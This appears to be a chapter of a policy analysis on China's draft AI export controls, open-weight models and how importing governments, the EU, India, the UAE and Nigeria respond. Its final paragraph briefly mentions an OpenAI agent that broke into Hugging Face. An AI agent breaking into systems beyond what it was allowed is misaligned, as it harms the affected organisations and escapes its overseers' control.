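### The draft of 16 October

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October the Commerce and Science Ministries proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI and the others in solar power and biomedicine. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) invited comments until 15 November. It also required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies, including those already under way, from the day of the notice until the final catalogue takes effect.

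*“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, groups the draft's controls under data, sensitive uses and computing hardware. Companies could not export AI models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls core data, and would need a licence to export models trained on the less sensitive "important data". They would also need a licence to export highly capable agents, and could not export agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The draft also restricts designs for AI chips and the fast connections that link them in large computing clusters.

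A separate test covers the strongest models. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese current-affairs magazine, explains that the core technology of a large model becomes restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 1047 and SB 53.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
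- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but meets the ranking condition. A restricted model can still reach foreigners in several ways, and the table shows how the draft would treat each.

| How a developer reaches users abroad | Treatment of a restricted model |
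|---|---|
| API (a connection through which a customer's software sends requests), app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Weights already public before export | Outside the controls |
| New release of weights | Automatic licence |
| Running the model in the company's own data centre abroad | Automatic licence |
| Licensing a private copy to a foreign company | Ordinary licence, which the ministry can refuse |
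| Selling the technology or the company to a foreign owner | Ordinary licence, which the ministry can refuse |

The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson described the automatic licence as nearly immediate in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an official question-and-answer text. A Chinese developer that wanted foreign customers to run a large model themselves would therefore find it easier to publish the weights than to sell one private copy. Like the Diffusion Rule, the draft restricts the movement of closed weights and favours published ones. Yuyuan Tantian nevertheless presents the two policies as opposites, arguing that Washington sorted countries by trustworthiness while Beijing uses technical thresholds that apply to everyone.

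On these terms, open-weight developers would lose little. ERNIE 5.0 gets no exemption for published technology, so it would be harder to supply to a foreign customer that wants to run it privately. Founders who hope to sell their companies abroad would lose the most. Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. In April 2026, the Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the deal. Rong argues that this case pushed the government towards clearer rules on which technologies a company may transfer.

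### Has China cooled on openness?

Prediction 4 is that countries behind the leaders will favour openness, then support it less as they catch up. The July talks fit this prediction, since officials considered barring releases just as Chinese labs were catching up with American ones. A government also has little reason to punish people for distilling its companies' models until those models are worth copying.

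The catalogue also seems to follow China's competitive position. The spokesperson said the ministries would remove technologies from it once they were no longer advanced. The 2025 revision added methods for making lithium batteries, and the American translators of MOFCOM's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) took this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them. The top-ten condition for AI models also depends on competitive position. A closed model that ranks ninth when its developer finishes it and twelfth three months later can leave the restricted group if it falls below the other thresholds, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

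But the rule the ministries drafted does not restrict open release in the way predicted. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, a few weeks after registration became compulsory. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed registration and went ahead with open release and licensing abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) adds that neither company had immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. The prediction has also not yet had its clearest test, because Chinese models still trail the best American ones by some months. So far, the evidence points to a growing interest in control but not to a retreat from openness.

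Fear of misuse could explain China's growing interest in control, whatever its rank in AI. The ministry justified the draft partly by the danger that criminals or hostile groups could use AI to write malicious software, and it proposed banning the export of technology that writes such software automatically. Reuters reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) that the hacking abilities of models like Mythos had worried Beijing, and that China and the United States set up a channel in September for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. These concerns are probably sincere, since Chinese banks and power stations are as exposed to hacking as anyone else's.

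Under the draft, however, the ministry would examine a private sale to one known foreign company more closely than a release to everyone, including criminals. A government chiefly worried about misuse would do the reverse. Chinese officials may think that publishing adds little danger. A senior engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States, the only rival with enough, already has stronger models. This argument is less convincing for attacks that need only a modest number of rented chips, as the committees' account of Z.AI's own model suggests.

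The draft could also be a response to American controls. The ministry denies that it targets any country, but Cui Fan, a trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), said that unnamed countries were restricting China's research while forcing it to transfer technology. Cui thought the catalogue would stop them from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese work. FDD likewise described the July proposals as mirroring the American control on Anthropic. The ministries published their draft more than three months after Washington lifted that control, which does not fit a simple tit-for-tat. The draft could still be a response to American limits on chips, which remained in force throughout.

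The Manus case best explains why the draft's registration duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes of control, but not ordinary sales of AI services. Protecting valuable companies from foreign buyers is partly a response to American rivalry and partly what the theory predicts for a country that is catching up. It doesn't require limits on published weights, because anyone can download them without buying the company.

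### Reading interests from official acts

Official acts do not reliably show what a country gains or loses, because the people who write them disagree and bargain. Two lawyers who took part in the Chinese consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had changed the AI controls after the first draft and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. The exemptions for open release may reflect the wishes of Alibaba and DeepSeek as much as a judgement about the national interest. In Washington, the Commerce Department blocked foreigners' access to an American model while a White House adviser was praising open models.

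Leaks also exaggerate a government's wishes, because ministries discuss options that they never intend to adopt, sometimes to see how companies react. The option of barring public release came from anonymous accounts of private meetings. Public explanations tend to understate what a government wants. A ministry would cite security whether it wanted to protect commercial secrets or feared cyberattacks, and a state broadcaster has good reason to describe registration as easy.

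The absence of an American limit on open release is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that officials like open models, that they can't agree, or that they have no legal power to stop publication. The Chinese government has that power over its own companies, and the automatic licence gives it a point at which to use it. If the ministry refused a licence for a strong open model, it would be giving up foreign users and influence to keep the model at home. That would be much stronger evidence of its priorities than the current draft.

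## Government action in countries that import AI models

China's draft export rules leave its developers free to publish their models, so most of the world can still download them. Governments without a leading lab of their own must decide which foreign models their ministries, banks and companies will depend on.

### Renting or downloading

A government that imports AI models can rent a closed model or run an open-weight one itself. The best closed models are American and offer the strongest performance. Renting one requires no machines, but the supplier or the supplier's government can end access. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and nobody can take a government's copy away, but running it takes chips and engineers.

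The risk of losing access affects whether a government should rent a closed model or use an open one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model is worth 100 a year to a ministry and an open one 85, and that a sudden cut-off from the closed model would cause 100 in losses from disruption. If the yearly chance of a cut-off is *p*, renting the closed model is worth 100 − 100*p*, so the ministry should rent as long as *p* is below 15%. If it keeps an open model ready as a fallback, a cut-off might cause only 20 in losses, and renting would make sense up to a *p* of 75%. A government that worries about losing access therefore has reason to keep an open model ready even if it rarely uses it.

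### After the June 2026 order

The American order that took Anthropic's two most capable models offline on 12 June 2026 lasted only about three weeks, but after it a foreign government could no longer treat *p* as zero. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the order taught governments and businesses abroad that depending on American AI is a risk. It says that three releases that month were no coincidence. Z.AI released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as available without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and the Japanese lab Sakana AI also launched a product called Fugu Ultra in June.

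Rio's model is weak evidence for that. Gonçalves (2026) reports in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* that IplanRio, the city's computing company, presented Rio 3.5 Open as a strong performer in programming, reasoning and mathematics. Nex-AGI, a lab in Shanghai, soon objected that the model was mostly its own work. On the programming site GitHub, a Nex-AGI contributor called 00INDEX writes that each of the Rio model's weights is roughly 0.6 times the matching weight in Nex-AGI's model plus 0.4 times the one in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Merging two models this way takes almost no computing power, but it works only if they have the same layout.

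IplanRio confirmed the merger, apologised for not crediting Nex-AGI, and said it had published test files by mistake before completing further training. Both licences allowed the merger. In its statement to Gonçalves, the company said it chose this approach for its low cost and that the project reduced dependence on foreign software, but did not mention the American order. The company described a planned schedule, which suggests that the project began before 12 June, though the order may have affected when the city announced it.

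The city is also working with an American company on energy and urban planning while it adapts Chinese weights for its own model. IplanRio arranged the partnership with X, the innovation lab of Google's parent company, in November 2025, according to Prefeitura do Rio's *Prefeitura firma parceria inédita para impulsionar a inovação e o crescimento econômico* (2025).

Sakana AI did respond to the order explicitly. In *Sakana Fugu*, the company promises performance close to Fable 5's "without the risk of export controls". Fugu is a language model trained to split a task among other companies' models and combine their answers. If one supplier withdraws, Fugu sends the work to another. But the models it calls include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Pokee's *Sakana AI Ships Fugu, an Orchestration Model That Claims Fable 5 Performance*, and Sakana AI said it would add open models only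 later. Spreading work over several American labs protects a customer against a dispute with one of them, but much less against the US government, which could restrict them all at once.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a Politico report that American industry executives also feared the order would undercut a Commerce Department programme to sell American AI abroad, to which 78 companies had applied. The American data company Palantir told customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could control their own fate.

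### Europe's open-source exemption

The European Union's first proposal for its AI Act, in 2021, predated ChatGPT and regulated particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many purposes. Its text exempted free and open-source components, except foundation models.

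France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper in November 2023, arguing that the risks lie in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself. They wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They asked for lighter treatment of all foundation models, including closed ones.

Many people suspected that France was protecting Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers. Mistral had published the weights of its first model in September. Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate products instead of models. Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha, which mostly sold closed models.

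Negotiators settled the matter in December 2023, and the EU adopted the final law in 2024. It puts duties on the developers of all general-purpose models but exempts open-source developers from some of them. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

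| Duty on the developer | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
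| Assess risks, test the model against attack and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

A separate clause exempts AI systems released under open-source licences from the Act, unless somebody uses them for a purpose the law restricts, such as screening job applicants.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. The exemption would probably not help Moonshot, because K3's size suggests that its training used far more than 10^25 operations. Sharma (2026) also notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and the Commission does not count such a licence as open-source. In any case, the Commission can fine a developer but cannot recall the copies that Europeans have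 already downloaded.

The joint paper is the action most plausibly explained as industrial policy for one firm. In it, three governments tried to spare all developers from binding rules when Europe had only a few to protect. In February 2024, weeks before Parliament's final vote, Mistral launched its best model as a paid service without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of Parliament complained that Mistral had lobbied them in the name of European independence and openness when it was about to close its best model and work with a large American company.

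The exemption has origins beyond Mistral. Parliament had already exempted open-source components before Mistral released anything, and in July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and other organisations published a joint paper asking for rules that open-source developers could meet. The exemption also reduces paperwork for universities and small firms that publish models. It is narrow, however, because it leaves the copyright duties in place and excludes models of the size Mistral needed to build to catch up.

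The threshold of 10^25 operations favoured Europe when negotiators chose it. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, puts that at about the level of GPT-4, which American labs had reached but Mistral had not. As developers everywhere train larger models, more European models will cross the threshold.

### India, the United Arab Emirates and Nigeria

India has welcomed open models of any origin while funding its own. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for open-source systems that build trust and transparency. Days earlier, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, although the finance ministry was telling its staff not to use DeepSeek or ChatGPT on office computers. The government gave the start-up Sarvam AI subsidised chips to train a national model. At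 the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters and said it would release them openly. India had reason to fear dependence on Washington. According to CSIS, the Biden administration's 2025 rule, which never took effect, would have capped India at about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, until the end of 2027, while close allies could buy almost freely.

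The United Arab Emirates publishes models but depends on American chips. A research institute funded by Abu Dhabi's government released the weights of its Falcon 40B model in 2023 and soon waived royalties on commercial use. A later Emirati model, K2-Think, builds on Alibaba's Qwen, as Graylin and Rosenwasser note. The Emirates also spent months negotiating a partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. In July 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* carried the headline that Washington had relaxed chip controls for the Emirates after their support in the Iran conflict. Losing a Chinese base model would do the Emirates little harm because they could build on another, but they have no replacement for the chips.

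In September 2025 Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, launched N-ATLAS, a model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English, and presented it as an open resource for developers. The government's partner, the start-up Awarri, adapted it from a small version of Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta. Few private companies would pay for such a model, because speakers of these languages spend little on AI. According to Sharma, African projects of this kind rely heavily on American cloud companies and grants. That may change, since Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and has launched an Arabic model alongside a new cloud region in Egypt, while American companies publish fewer strong open models than they did when Awarri chose Llama.

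### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for AI (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Officials from 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China brings the total to 29, so no member of the European Union or the G7 appears to have joined, unless Japan was among the unnamed Asian countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the Asian members.

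Eight more countries signed the agreement at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November there were 38 founding members, and China became the first to ratify it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

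Joining the organisation is weak evidence of a government's view of open models. The ministry's notice describes the organisation's purpose as international cooperation and the safe, fair development of AI, and mentions neither weights nor open source. Zweifel-Keegan counts open-source collaboration among the organisation's goals, and days before the signing China had told a UN meeting that its cheap open models were a public good. But a poor country might join for training or computing power, or to please a large lender. Russia, Iran and Venezuela had little American goodwill to lose, since they were already under American arms embargoes and the 2025 chip rule would have shut them out altogether.

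Other members have not committed to one side. A photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister for public-sector innovation, at the ceremony, but Brazilian cities still do business with Google's parent company. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories and aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, while China's organisation mainly offers models and training.

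### The comparison with telecoms

Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, argues that China is repeating with AI what it did with telephone networks. Chinese state banks lent poor countries the money to buy equipment from Huawei and ZTE at prices that ordinary companies could not match. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit without demanding, as Western lenders would have, that it open its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia awarded huge contracts without competition, took on more than a decade of repayments, and lost so much bargaining power that it later split a contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

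Sharma argues that open weights now serve the same purpose as cheap credit. The model is free, but the chips, cloud services and engineers around it bring in money and make it harder for customers to switch suppliers. Alibaba's free Qwen models attract customers to its cloud business. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that turned out to be DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day, under American pressure. DeepSeek has designed a model around a data format meant for future Chinese chips, and chips from eight Chinese makers could run its newest model on the day it came out.

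Nobody can switch off a downloaded model from abroad. A phone network needs its maker's spare parts and software updates, but weights stored on a ministry's own machines keep working whatever the Chinese government does. Sharma accepts this, and also that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days rather than years. She points out that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a state using a Huawei backdoor to spy, so the fear of remote control may have been misplaced even for telecoms. Huawei had power because customers had to keep returning to it as their supplier.

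A ministry that keeps today's weights will still have a working model in two years, but open models improve quickly, so that model will be much weaker than what others have. The ministry will need newer releases, but it can stay with its current supplier or take them from somebody else. According to Sharma, Southeast Asia's main regional models have used both American and Chinese bases, and Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model now builds on Qwen. Singapore had earlier adapted models from Meta and Google. If it could move from an American base to a Chinese one, it could presumably move back, as long as American companies keep publishing good models.

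The telecoms comparison fits the chips, data centres and training around a model much better than it fits the weights. Sharma makes a similar distinction and calls the dependence on the models themselves shallow for now. Huawei's chips in a state data centre, like its radio masts, would be expensive to replace. Beijing could create dependence on weights too if it stopped new releases, and in September Sharma noted reports that it was considering controls. The October draft instead made publishing easier than selling a private copy.

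### Do countries behind the leaders favour openness?

Theory predicts that countries behind the leaders will favour openness, but support it less as they catch up. India, the United Arab Emirates and Nigeria have all paid for models that they or their partners released openly, and the EU gave open-source developers lighter legal obligations than closed ones, which fits the first part of the prediction. None of them has caught up, so the second part remains untested, although Mistral became less open as its models improved.

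A government gives up nothing politically by using a free model, so its use of one is weak evidence that it prefers openness. Most importers may just want cheap AI, and would rent a closed model if the price were low and the supply secure. Resisting pressure from Washington would be better evidence, but Malaysia gave way within a day. The EU's law fits the prediction only partly, because it doesn't ease the rules for the most capable open models, which European firms might want most. European officials may fear misuse as much as American officials do, even though they have no leading lab to protect.

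Wealthy American allies have more to lose by choosing Chinese models. The 2025 chip rule gave 18 countries, including Britain, France and Japan, almost unlimited access to American chips, and several of these countries share intelligence with the United States. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025 but, like the American states with similar bans, did not stop companies from downloading the weights. If Washington banned Chinese models and asked its allies to follow, they would have to weigh those ties against the money their start-ups save by using the models.

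*What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House in the week when talk of an American ban was loudest, argues that Britain should refuse to join one. A ban would fall hardest on British firms that cannot afford the largest American labs' fees. It would also leave models as capable as before, since the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face ran on American chips in an American data centre. But the British government, unlike Chatham House, has to keep Washington's trust. Its AI Security Institute had just tested Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart, and a public refusal could put that kind of cooperation at risk.
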